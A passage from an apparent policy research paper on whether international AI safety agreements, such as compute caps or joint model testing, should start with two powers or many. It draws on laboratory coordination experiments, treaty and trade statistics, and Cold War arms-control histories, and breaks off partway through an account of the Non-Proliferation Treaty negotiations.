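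Some of this depends on the rules of the talks and on whether side payments are possible. *Trade Negotiations under Alternative Bargaining Structure* (Sen and Biswas, 2015) lets the leader go ahead with whichever countries accept a joint offer, and the stumbling block never occurs. Without side payments, the leader gets the same from the wide agreement however it is reached, so it would strictly prefer sequential talks only if it meant to stop at a two-party agreement.

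Aghion and colleagues observe that environmental agreements usually benefit outsiders, and a compute cap probably would too. If the United States and China limited their largest training runs, other countries would be safer and might also catch up, so persuading them to join later would be harder. This is a reason to include from the start any other country that could soon train comparable models. A testing standard may work the opposite way. If two large markets bought only AI models that had passed their tests, developers elsewhere would lose customers, and their governments would have a reason to join.

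### How an early deal can help

An early two-party deal can provide information for later, larger talks. Two institutes that have tested a model together know how long the work takes and how much access they need, which a larger group would otherwise have to guess. The deal also shows what two governments will accept, although a government that expects its terms to become a precedent may bargain harder over them.

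A two-party agreement can also supply a text for others to work from. Most countries that invest abroad begin negotiations with their own model treaty, and Thompson and Verdier argue that this familiar structure makes each new treaty easy to conclude. But an international body can supply the text instead. A United Nations commission produced the drafts for many human rights treaties, and its officials helped to reconcile different views.

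Finally, an early deal can reduce the number of holdouts. Aghion and colleagues cite two arguments from the trade debate. Lawrence Summers thought a few blocs could negotiate more easily than many separate countries, and Richard Baldwin argued that closer integration among some countries gives the rest more reason to join them. The second effect may involve some coercion. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, argues that states sometimes join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they were before it existed, because the others would go ahead without them. He calls this "go-it-alone power" and finds it in European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. A state that can go ahead alone, or with one partner, may therefore overcome the bargaining strength of a state that is happy with no agreement.

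Early partners may worry that later members will get better terms. Trade agreements address this with most-favoured-nation clauses, which automatically give a partner any lower tariffs that a country later grants to others. According to Thompson and Verdier, these clauses made countries more willing to offer concessions in bilateral talks. An early AI agreement could similarly promise its first members any better access to test results that later members receive.

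### How it can hinder

The most obvious danger is that weak terms become permanent, because a reluctant state can fall back on the early deal and, if decisions require consensus, block anything stricter. But later agreements need not be as weak as the first. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups struggle to make their initial agreements deep, but they don't expect size to limit depth in follow-up agreements.

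Outsiders may resent an early deal both because they had no part in writing it and because it may leave them worse off. In the model Aghion and colleagues use, whenever the first deal harms outsiders, the last country to join gets less than it would have got in joint talks. If three identical countries didn't know which of them would lead, they could protect whichever would end up with the least by banning sequential talks.

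The early partners may also stop wanting to widen the agreement, because they already have most of what they wanted or because the remaining states have come to demand too much in return for joining. Expecting this can prevent even the first deal. Suppose Japan would share its testing methods with the United States only if China later joined. If Japan suspects that the United States will be content with two members, it may refuse to start. Aghion and colleagues show that the leader can solve this problem by binding itself to invite the third country, or by promising its first partner a larger payment if the third never joins. Both solutions work only if the first partner believes the leader will keep its promise.

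A state may also refuse to go first because it hopes others will act without it. If the leader can turn to *b* after *a* refuses, and *a* would benefit from a deal between the leader and *b*, *a* will demand a lot in return for joining. Aghion and colleagues find that the wide agreement can then fail even though it would be best for the three countries together. This happens only when one of the two followers would gain from being left out of a deal between the other two countries and the other follower would lose.

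### Two orders for the five states

In the five-state example, A, B, C, D and E want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 joint evaluations a year. When all five negotiate at once and must all agree, they settle on between 2 and 4.

Suppose the allies D and E begin instead, agree on nine evaluations, and let any state join on the same terms. C joins because nine is only three more than it wants, while none is six fewer. A and B stay out. If the rivals A and E begin, A will accept no more than four. Suppose they settle on three. B, C and D join because they all prefer three evaluations to none. But the states can no longer agree on four, because A, which would have accepted four when the alternative was none, can now keep three, which is closer to what it wants.

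Now suppose a serious incident makes A want six evaluations a year. If D and E went first, A joins their agreement, and four states take part in nine evaluations a year. If A and E went first, A no longer blocks an increase, but B does. B wants four, so with three already in place it will accept at most five. Starting with the willing states gives a much better result here, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

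D and E might not have to wait for an incident. If they kept untested models out of their markets, and this harmed A as much as being six evaluations away from its preferred number, A would join their agreement at nine evaluations even though it still wanted only two. A would then be worse off than before D and E made their deal, which is Gruber's point.

The comparison changes if A has the only models worth testing. If neither an incident nor pressure can get A to accept more evaluations, an agreement on three that includes A is better than an agreement on nine that leaves it out.

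## Laboratory experiments on common minimums and growing groups

In the theories discussed so far, a common level stays low because some state wants it low or because states leave the work to others. Laboratory experiments show that it can also stay low when everyone wants it high.

In an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each player privately chose a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The players could not talk to each other. In each round a player earned, in dollars,

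0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own number)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Nobody can gain by free-riding, because a player who chooses 1 while the rest choose 7 also gets only $0.70. The others then get just $0.10, since they paid for effort that didn't raise the lowest number. Everyone therefore does best by matching the lowest number they expect anyone else to choose, so a single cautious player gives all the others a reason to choose a lower number.

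This makes large groups fragile. Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is a better than even chance that they all choose 7. In a pair, a player only needs to think the partner is slightly more likely to choose 7 than 1. In a group of 16, a player must be about 95 per cent sure that each of the other 15 will choose 7.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 players, the lowest number was 1 in every round from the fourth onwards. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined these results with those of later experiments on similar games. The table gives the lowest number in the fifth round.

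| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The replications agree closely, and the common minimum falls most steeply when a third player joins. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubts about what the others will do.

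Underdal's least willing party prefers a lower level, whereas the players in these experiments all wanted the highest one and lacked only reassurance about what the others would do. Governments might be in the same position if they all feared the theft of model weights. Communication helped small groups, but Weber cites experiments in which large groups still found coordination difficult when they could communicate. Changed incentives helped some groups of seven or eight.

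### Growing a group from a pair

Weber's own experiment tested whether a large group can keep the confidence of a small one. He used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower, so a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Five groups started with all 12 students and played for 12 rounds, and the lowest number chosen fell to 1 in all five.

In 12 other sessions, two students began and the rest joined, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. Each session lasted 22 rounds, and everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the lowest number from every round. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and learned nothing about earlier rounds.

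Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, three still had a lowest number of 7 when they reached twelve members. The lowest number was 5 in another group, 3 in another, and had fallen to 1 in the remaining four. Those four stayed above 1 until they had more than nine members. In all three groups with uninformed newcomers, the lowest number had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members, although their founding pairs had done well. In each of these three groups, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 the first time they played.

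Newcomers therefore had to know what the group had achieved before they arrived. The founders also had to know that the newcomers knew this, because otherwise they had reason to expect the newcomers to choose low, and to protect themselves by choosing low too. For an AI agreement, this would mean showing later members a credible record that the first members had kept their promises. A confidential arrangement between two governments might work well but give a third government no reason to trust it.

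The evidence that groups do better by starting small and growing is suggestive but not strong. Players in the same session influence one another, so the safest test treats each session as a single observation. On that test, if growing made no difference, an advantage at least this big over groups that started large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

The speed of growth also seems to matter. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each group, the manager, decide when to add players. All four managers expanded too quickly, and the lowest number chosen in their groups fell. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and reached twelve players with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. In one session, players came to expect the lowest number to drop by one whenever someone joined, and some began to lower their choices in advance. Governments might similarly come to expect weaker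 terms with each new member if an AI agreement weakened its terms for each of the first few.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, removed the fixed schedule and let players leave or merge their groups in a game that rewarded larger groups. Large, efficient groups came to dominate most of the communities in the experiment. They grew from small "seed groups" whose members chose the highest effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped. Initially doubtful players eventually did the same.

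These results are the best experimental support for starting with two parties, but the newcomers in Weber's experiment had the same payoffs as the founders and needed only reassurance. Reassurance won't win over a state that prefers weaker terms, as the later members do in the formal model of sequential accession.

### Letting the lowest proposal bind everyone

Players in the minimum-effort game have no reason to free-ride. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, studied a game in which they do. Groups of ten students played ten paid rounds together, and in each round a student could contribute between 0 and 100 points to a common project. The student then earned

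10 × (total contributions of all ten) − (own contribution)²

A student who cares only about money contributes 5. If all ten do this, each earns 475 points. If all ten contribute 50, which is best for the group, each earns 2,500.

The experiment compared five rules, with ten groups playing under each. Three of the rules let students choose whether to join a coalition. Under the first, members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, and under the second, half that amount. Under the third, every member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members, who could still contribute more. The other two rules had no coalition. The table gives averages over the ten rounds.

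| Rule | Coalition members | Total contributions of the ten | Earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition, free contributions | none | 123 | 905 |
| Coalition does what is best for its members | 3.5 | 121 | 959 |
| Coalition does half as much | 3.2 | 85 | 727 |
| Lowest proposal binds coalition members | 5.1 | 148 | 1,060 |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten, with no choice about joining | all ten | 221 | 1,419 |

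Coalitions that had to do what was best for their members attracted about three players, as Barrett's theory predicts, and total contributions were no higher than when players contributed freely. When the lowest proposal was binding instead, coalitions gained one or two more members and total contributions rose by about a fifth. The increase in membership is statistically solid, but the increase over free contributions is only weakly significant.

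Asking less of members did not attract more of them. In theory, six players should have joined when the coalition required half as much, but only about three did. A modest treaty therefore won't necessarily attract more countries. Dannenberg and her co-authors think that players joined more readily under the lowest-proposal rule because they could influence the terms after seeing how many others had joined. Governments may likewise care more about having a say over an AI agreement than about getting easy terms written by others.

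The coalitions still faced a trade-off between breadth and depth. The larger they were, the further their binding minimum fell below what would have been best for their members. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a relatively demanding minimum. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the published version of this research, concludes that this trade-off makes voluntary coalitions do worse than a rule that obliges everyone to take part.

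When all ten members had to take part, average contributions rose from 16.8 in the first five rounds to 27.5 in the last five. When members could contribute freely, the average fell from 15.7 to 8.9. But some groups of ten never improved much, because some members kept proposing low minimums. This ceiling effect occurred even though all members had identical payoffs and would have earned more by proposing more.

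A different voting rule may not help much either. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares coalitions that set their contributions by unanimity, by qualified majority and by simple majority. The voting rule changed the depth and breadth of the coalitions but made no significant difference to how well the players did overall.

### Why a binding minimum can raise proposals

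Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, gave the parties different interests and let them bargain. Four players started with different amounts of money and could invest some of it in a common project. Each unit invested cost the investor 1 and returned 0.4 to each of two players, 0.6 to the third and 0.8 to the fourth, up to a limit. Each player therefore lost money on its own investment, but the group got back 2.2 for every unit. The best total for the group was 300.

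Players first decided whether to take part in the negotiations. Those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals before they committed themselves. The experiment involved 500 people, mostly students, who played five rounds with randomly changing partners. There were three kinds of negotiation:

- Each player promised an amount for itself alone.
- Players negotiated differentiated commitments, a list of separate amounts that every negotiator had to accept.
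- Players proposed one minimum for all negotiators, and the lowest proposal became the common commitment.

In some sessions the computer enforced commitments, while in others players could break them freely. The table gives investments as a share of the level that was best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Took part, with enforcement | Invested, with enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
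|---|---|---|---|
| Individual promises | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Differentiated commitments | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum did best, even though the least generous negotiator sets it, because it makes each player's offer conditional on everyone else's. Suppose each of four players gets back 0.4 for every unit that any of them invests. A player who promises one more unit for itself alone pays 1 and gets back 0.4. If the player has instead proposed the lowest common minimum and raises its proposal by one, all four invest another unit, provided the other proposals are at least that high. The player still pays 1 but gets back 1.6. If somebody else has proposed a lower minimum, raising its own proposal costs the player nothing. A generous proposal is also safe because nobody has to invest more than they proposed. Schmidt and Ockenfels call this reciprocity,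 or "I will if you will".

The same arithmetic can count against starting with two parties. If only two players negotiate, one who gets back 0.4 per unit gains 0.8 from raising the minimum by one, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. In theory, a pair that includes such a player agrees on nothing, while three players would agree to invest as much as they could. Pairs did well in the minimum-effort game because each player had only one other person to worry about, but here such a pair is too small to produce enough benefit. A US–Chinese compute limit would avoid this problem only if the two countries' restraint alone removed enough of the danger to be worthwhile for each of them.

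The experiment does not contradict Underdal's law, because even the least willing players wanted a high level of investment. In the four-player group, two players would ideally want everyone to invest 85, and the other two would want 75. The lower figure is also the best level for the group. If one player had wanted only 10, the same rule would have held the common commitment to 10. A binding minimum encourages parties to propose what they really want, but it does not make a reluctant party want more. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept this and warn that including every unwilling country on these terms would prevent cooperation. They favour starting with a club of major powers, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, then using border taxes and financial support to bring in others.

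Their results also show that differentiated commitments can be hard to agree on. Negotiators who had to agree on a list of separate amounts did so only 43 per cent of the time. When they succeeded, they committed to 87 per cent of the best level, so the main problem was choosing one list among many. When all four players were identical and an equal split was the obvious choice, this kind of negotiation produced as much investment as the uniform minimum. Gilligan's model largely avoids this difficulty because one state proposes the whole list. The players had only three minutes, far less than diplomats have, although most said they had not needed more time.

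Negotiators of AI safety agreements may therefore find it easier to bargain over one number, such as a compute threshold, than over a separate schedule for every country. But a single number helps only if it means the same thing to everyone, and a count of joint evaluations may not, because evaluations can be thorough or superficial.

The uniform minimum produced more investment without enforcement than either alternative did with enforcement. This is encouraging for voluntary AI agreements, but players who made unenforced promises under the uniform rule committed to 78 per cent of the best level and delivered 52 per cent. Schmidt and Ockenfels report that most earlier experiments also found that minimum contributions promote cooperation.

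### Why governments may behave differently

Most players in these experiments were students who wanted to earn money, whereas governments that see each other as rivals may care more about staying ahead. If everyone chooses 7 in Weber's game, each player earns 90 cents. A player who drops to 6 earns 80 cents, while the others earn 70. A player who drops to 1 earns 30 cents, while the others lose 30. A player who values a ten-cent lead more than ten cents of earnings will therefore choose 1. Weber suggests that a wish to do better than others may explain why some groups faltered in the last rounds.

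The uniform minimum has a similar weakness. When four players raise it by one, the player with the highest return gains 2.2 overall, while a player with the lowest return gains 0.6. If these two are rivals, the second may refuse an agreement that would make it better off. A country might likewise object to a common compute cap if it expected its rival to benefit more. The success of anonymous pairs is therefore weak evidence about rivals.

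The students also knew what every choice would earn them. Governments setting a compute limit today do not know how much computing makes a model dangerous, or how much they would lose by delaying one. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews experiments in which groups pay to stay below a threshold that would bring heavy losses to everyone. Groups that know where the threshold is usually succeed. When they don't, coordination collapses, although people still contribute more than they would if there were no threshold.

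The players could also trust the reported results, because Weber collected every choice and wrote the lowest on the board, whereas a government might conceal a training run. But governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate on other matters, while the players in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment changed partners every round. That experiment's results without enforcement could therefore understate what governments would achieve.

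In all four experiments, everyone would have gained from full cooperation, though some could have gained more by letting others do the work. No player represented a government that expected to lose from any serious limit on AI, or one whose companies or legislature might refuse to carry out its promises.

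## Statistics on treaties: breadth, depth and the effect of earlier bilateral deals

The least willing state can set the level of an agreement only if it can block a decision, so it matters how often governments give one another that power. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from the International Regimes Database, which records how states make decisions under environmental agreements. An agreement may have different decision rules for different parts of its work, and the database counts each rule.

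| Decision rule | Share of formal rules | Share of rules in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27% | 21% |
| Consensus | 20% | 58% |
| Qualified majority | 22% | 8% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |
| Other voting | 3% | 0% |
| Right to opt out or object | 10% | 7% |
| No rule | 14% | 3% |
| Number of entries | 1,634 | 1,291 |

Unanimity and consensus together make up 47 per cent of the formal rules and 79 per cent of the rules in practice, so governments that could outvote a reluctant member often choose not to. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, allowed majority voting, but its members soon came to decide everything by consensus, according to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021). They wrote this practice into the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995.

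Consensus doesn't prove that the least willing state got its way, because states may have been pressured not to object. Bearce and colleagues accept that the eight-year talks that created the WTO ended only because the United States and the European Community used their power to end them. Bernauer and colleagues found no sign that environmental treaties with unanimous voting, which gives every member a veto, gain more members than other environmental treaties do.

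### Do larger treaties ask for less?

Counting members tests the ceiling effect only indirectly, because adding a willing state to a treaty doesn't lower the ceiling. But a larger group is more likely to include a reluctant state, so if the ceiling effect is common, treaties with more members should be shallower on average.

The evidence for this used to be, usually, a handful of cases. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom cited the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, whose members reached consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, they looked at the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Twenty agreements are better evidence than a single case, but with so few it is hard to tell whether the number of founders or the difficulty of the problem explains how much an agreement requires.

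Bernauer and colleagues used a much larger sample of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They noted whether each treaty contained certain features and compared how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open and what kind of problem it dealt with. The table shows how many more or fewer ratifications a treaty with each feature had than a similar treaty without it.

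| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Only the result for numerical targets clearly fits the idea that demanding treaties attract fewer members. The result for secretariats might fit too, if governments create them mainly for ambitious treaties, but it disappears when the sample excludes protocols. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries from joining. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the provisions are too weak, since they recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, not how strong the clause was.

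The very large figure for help to developing countries also needs caution. Negotiators are most likely to offer such help when a problem requires many poor countries to take part, so the wish for broad membership may have led to the help, as well as the help leading to broad membership. Even so, a side payment is a plausible reason for a poor country to ratify, and the effect was strongest among the poorest countries.

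In an AI treaty, a compute threshold would be the kind of numerical target that seems to deter countries from joining, while an inspection clause might deter fewer than diplomats fear. But a ratification count gives Luxembourg the same weight as China, so it is a poor measure of breadth for a compute treaty.

### What happened as the trade organisations grew

A treaty can also become shallower after it is signed, as new members join. Bearce and colleagues point out that the few tests comparing agreements at their founding found little trade-off between breadth and depth, and one even found that agreements with more founders were deeper on paper. They therefore followed the GATT and the WTO over time. They measured depth by how much more two countries trade when both are members, which has the advantage of capturing what countries do rather than what they promise.

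The estimate comes from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. This version also accounts for anything permanent about each pair of countries, such as a shared language, and anything that changes in either country from year to year, such as a recession. The extra trade between members that these factors don't explain is the estimated effect of membership.

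Averaged over all years, joint membership of the GATT was associated with about 7 per cent more trade, joint membership of the WTO with about 15 per cent more, and joint membership of smaller preferential trade agreements, in which a few countries charge one another lower tariffs, with about 50 per cent more. The GATT's effect was about 20 per cent in 1948, when it had ten full members, and was no longer distinguishable from zero at around 60 members. The WTO's effect was greatest in 1995, when it had 98 members. Bearce and colleagues put that effect at roughly 48 per cent, although their printed coefficients imply about twice that. The WTO's effect had also faded by the time it had about 148 members.

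They repeated the test with two other methods, and the results for the GATT turned out to depend on the method.

| Data and method | Effect of the GATT as it grew | Effect of the WTO as it grew |
|---|---|---|
| 681,086 observations, 1948–2012 | Fell, and faded out at about 60 members | Fell, and faded out at about 148 |
| 1,039,979 observations, including pairs with no trade | None at any size | Fell, and faded out at about 125 |
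| 381,656 observations, 1946–2004, with weaker controls and informal participants included | Fell, but never faded out | Fell, and faded out at about 134 |

The more serious difficulty is that membership rose almost every year, so anything else that gradually made membership less valuable would look like an effect of size. For example, the founders made the easiest tariff cuts first, and later rounds might have achieved less even if nobody else had joined. Countries that joined late may also have had less to gain from membership, which would lower the average without reducing the founders' gains.

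Bearce and colleagues blame consensus for the decline, and they have some direct evidence. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Governments fully complied with only about two-fifths of the rulings in favour of the complaining country, and in nearly a third of cases they did not comply at all. The WTO removed this veto, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges, and the United States did so until, by December 2019, only one was left. This is good evidence that consensus lets a reluctant state weaken an existing agreement, but weaker evidence about the effect of having more members, because the United States could have done the same in an organisation of ten.

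Chacha and Nussipov predicted that larger groups would agree on less in their first trade agreement, but that group size would not limit later ones. Data on 234 agreements supported this. Group size also did not limit agreements between a regional bloc and an outsider. They think members learn from the first agreement how to cooperate more deeply, and that a bloc that has already settled its internal differences can negotiate almost like a single country. An AI agreement between many governments might therefore start shallow and deepen later. However, groups are likely to negotiate a second agreement only if the first went reasonably well, so some of the improvement may come from less successful groups dropping out of the data.

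### Agreements that gain members and rules

If size weakens agreements, it is useful to know whether some agreements gain both members and obligations over time. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, and counts how often governments amended each one and how many countries joined after it came into force. It tests whether trade provisions, such as a ban on importing hazardous waste or a rule that makes it easier to sell environmental goods abroad, explain these changes.

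Each additional provision that restricted trade was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more new members, after allowing for an agreement's length and age. Provisions that encouraged trade had no clear association with either. In a random sample of 183 amendments, about 90 per cent clearly or probably improved environmental governance and only about 2 per cent reduced protection, so more amendments did not generally mean weaker rules.

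Restrictions might attract members partly because companies outside the agreement lose customers and put pressure on their governments. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention refused to import tuna from ships registered in certain non-member countries. Belize, Honduras, Panama and others then reformed their fishing practices and joined. Companies that sell cleaner products may also benefit from restrictions and then lobby their own governments for stricter rules.

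The link with new members is less secure than the link with amendments. It shrinks by more than half after controlling for the number of founding members, and is then only weakly significant. The link with amendments appears only in agreements with an amendment procedure, so negotiators of an AI agreement would need to include one to be able to tighten a compute threshold later. And negotiators may include trade restrictions mainly in agreements they already expect to grow.

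The same data give some support to starting with powerful states. Agreements that the United States signed at the start later gained nearly five times as many members as others, and those with the European Union among the original signatories gained about two and a half times as many. This might be because large markets attract other countries, or because the United States and the European Union prefer to sign agreements that are likely to be popular.

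For AI, the closest equivalent to a trade restriction would probably be a rule that members sell advanced chips only to other members, or admit only AI models that have passed the agreed tests. Such rules would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips and has a huge home market, and that country's consent may matter most.

### Do bilateral trade deals help or hinder wider ones?

Trade provides the best statistics on the order of talks, because many governments have made bilateral and regional deals while also negotiating worldwide, and because tariffs are easy to measure. Under WTO rules, a country normally charges every other member the same general tariff on a product, but it can charge less to partners in a preferential agreement. If early deals help wider cooperation, countries should later lower the general tariff on the products these deals cover. If early deals hinder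 it, the general tariff should stay higher on those products than on others.

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, concluded from detailed product data that the preferences the United States granted in early deals held back its multilateral tariff cuts. His review of the evidence, *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006), reports the same pattern for the European Union in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that led to the WTO.

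Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?*, found the opposite in ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001. When a country cut its tariff in an industry for its regional partners, it tended to cut the tariff for outsiders there too, and by more if the partners were important suppliers. The effect did not occur in customs unions, whose members set a common external tariff and can't lower it on their own.

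What the countries wanted from their deals is probably part of the explanation. Limão's *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* models a country that offers lower tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards or patents. Suppose it charges everyone else 10 per cent and its partner nothing. It can then threaten to impose the full 10 per cent if the partner stops cooperating. If worldwide talks reduce the general tariff to 4 per cent, the threat shrinks to 4 per cent and the country can demand less in return, so it has a reason to resist the worldwide cut. Consistent with this, *Preferential trade agreements*, a case study of American imports, finds the harmful effect only for goods that received the full preference.

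The height of the tariffs probably matters too. Suppose a Latin American country charges 30 per cent on a machine that an outsider sells for 100 and a regional partner for 120. With the tariff, the prices are 130 and 156, so buyers choose the outsider and the government collects 30. If a regional deal removes the partner's tariff, buyers switch to the partner at 120 and save 10, but the government loses 30, so the country is worse off by 20. It can reverse this loss by cutting the outsider's tariff to 15 per cent, which lowers the outsider's price to 115, and buyers switch back. If the general tariff had been 5 per cent, buyers would never have switched, and the deal would have created no pressure to cut it. Latin American tariffs were generally high in this period, while American and European tariffs were already low on most goods.

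The two sides also measured different things. Limão studied commitments that the United States made in worldwide negotiations, where holding back a tariff cut may earn concessions from others. Estevadeordal and colleagues studied the tariffs that countries actually charged, which each government could reduce whenever it liked. Regional deals could encourage governments to open their markets on their own while making them more stubborn in negotiations. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, but Limão's is more relevant to whether an early AI deal would help later talks.

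An AI deal could resemble either case. Suppose the United States gives an ally early access to advanced chips in return for help with export controls. If every country later got the same access, the ally would lose its advantage and Washington would lose its leverage, so Washington would have a reason to oppose a wider agreement. By contrast, two institutes that share a testing method lose little when a third adopts it, and both gain if the third finds a danger they missed.

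The form of the reward can therefore matter as much as the order of talks. *Trade Preferences to Small Developing Countries and the Welfare Costs* proposes that rich countries replace the lower tariffs they grant the poorest countries with a fixed subsidy on imports from them. The poorest countries would then keep their advantage even if tariffs fell for everyone, so the rich countries would no longer need to hold up wider cuts to protect it. The estimated gain for 170 countries is about 10 per cent of what they might have gained from the WTO's unfinished Doha round. Similarly, a government could reward an early AI partner with money or staff for its testing institute, which would not lose their value when others joined.

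### Governments choose the order they expect to work

All these statistics come from agreements for which governments chose whether to negotiate, with whom and in what order. This selection can completely hide a trade-off between breadth and depth. Suppose half of all proposed strict treaties would attract 20 members and half 80, while half of all proposed loose ones would attract 70 and half 90. Strict treaties would then average 50 members and loose ones 80. But if governments drop any proposal that would attract fewer than 50, the remaining strict treaties also average 80, and the data show no trade-off.

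Bernauer and colleagues argue that negotiators do not complete only those treaties that nearly everyone likes. If they did, the number of ratifications would hardly vary, yet it ranges from 1 to 180. Their main results are also similar for rich and poor countries, for large and small ones, and for democracies and autocracies. This is a fair reply to the claim that treaties merely record what everyone already wanted, but the results can still be distorted if negotiators abandon only some of the unpopular treaties. They concede that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries from joining, because negotiators may have weakened the text in advance to attract members. To correct for this, they would need to find, for each design feature, something that affects whether a treaty has the feature but does not otherwise affect who joins. They consider this impossible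 for all eight features in their analysis.

The order of talks raises a similar problem, because wider negotiations can affect smaller deals. *The “Emulator Effect” of the Uruguay Round on US Regionalism* (2014) presents evidence that multilateral agreements shape later regional ones, partly because a new regional deal can bring larger benefits when general tariffs are low. Earlier researchers had noticed that countries sign more preferential agreements while GATT talks are under way, and suggested that these countries want a stronger bargaining position. Bearce and colleagues suggest that the countries may instead be frustrated with slow progress. If so, the slow talks cause the smaller deals, and someone who looked only at the two trends might wrongly conclude that the deals delayed the talks.

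Limão's study and the one by Estevadeordal and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing products within the same country. A change in American enthusiasm for worldwide talks would affect shoes and steel at the same time, so it can't easily explain why tariffs fell on one and not the other. But governments still choose which products to include in a deal, and they may protect the same sensitive industries in every negotiation.

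No such comparison is possible for a compute treaty, because it would have one threshold and perhaps one pair of founding governments. A serious AI accident might lead the United States and China to sign an agreement in the spring and fifty other states to sign a wider one in the autumn, even if the spring agreement had no influence on those other states.

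## Histories in which two powers agreed first

In five well-documented cases, two powers agreed on terms before a wider group did. In four of them, the two powers were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. The fifth, on bank capital, involved allies, the United States and Britain, so there is much less evidence about allies.

| Subject | Two-party text | Wider agreement | Time between them |
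|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 10 months |
| Biological weapons | Identical drafts, August 1971 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | 8 months |
| Chemical weapons | Wyoming memorandum, September 1989 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | 3 years 4 months |
| Encounters between warships | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, April 2014 | 42 years |
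| Bank capital | Joint proposal, January 1987 | Basel Accord, July 1988 | 18 months |

In every case except the naval one, a wider group was already discussing the subject when the two powers reached their deal. The two powers left those unfinished talks, settled something between themselves and brought a text back to the group.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and states with nuclear weapons not to pass them on. A committee of eighteen nations, with an American and a Soviet co-chairman, negotiated it in Geneva. The fullest account is ACDA (2025), a formerly classified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which describes the bargaining frankly but only from the American side.

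By 1965 each power had its own draft, but they disagreed about NATO. Washington was considering a nuclear force owned jointly by NATO members, and Moscow would not accept any wording that allowed it. In autumn 1966 Washington was ready to give up the joint force, but not to say so publicly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, suggested that the treaty state only what it prohibited. Both sides could then sign the same text and keep their own views of NATO's existing arrangements. By December they had a tentative text of the two main articles.

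The Americans had told their allies about the talks but not consulted them on the wording. The West German chancellor publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster, and his government accepted the articles only after months of discussion and written American interpretations. Soviet officials neither endorsed nor rejected these interpretations. ACDA believed a rejection would have wrecked the treaty.

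Inspections were even harder to settle. The United States wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect civilian nuclear activities in every member state without nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours already had their own inspection system, Euratom, and feared that IAEA inspections would break up Euratom and let inspectors spy on their industries. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom let allies inspect one another. The two powers therefore left inspections out of the drafts they submitted on 24 August 1967. The Soviet Union refused to present a joint document, so each government submitted the same text separately.

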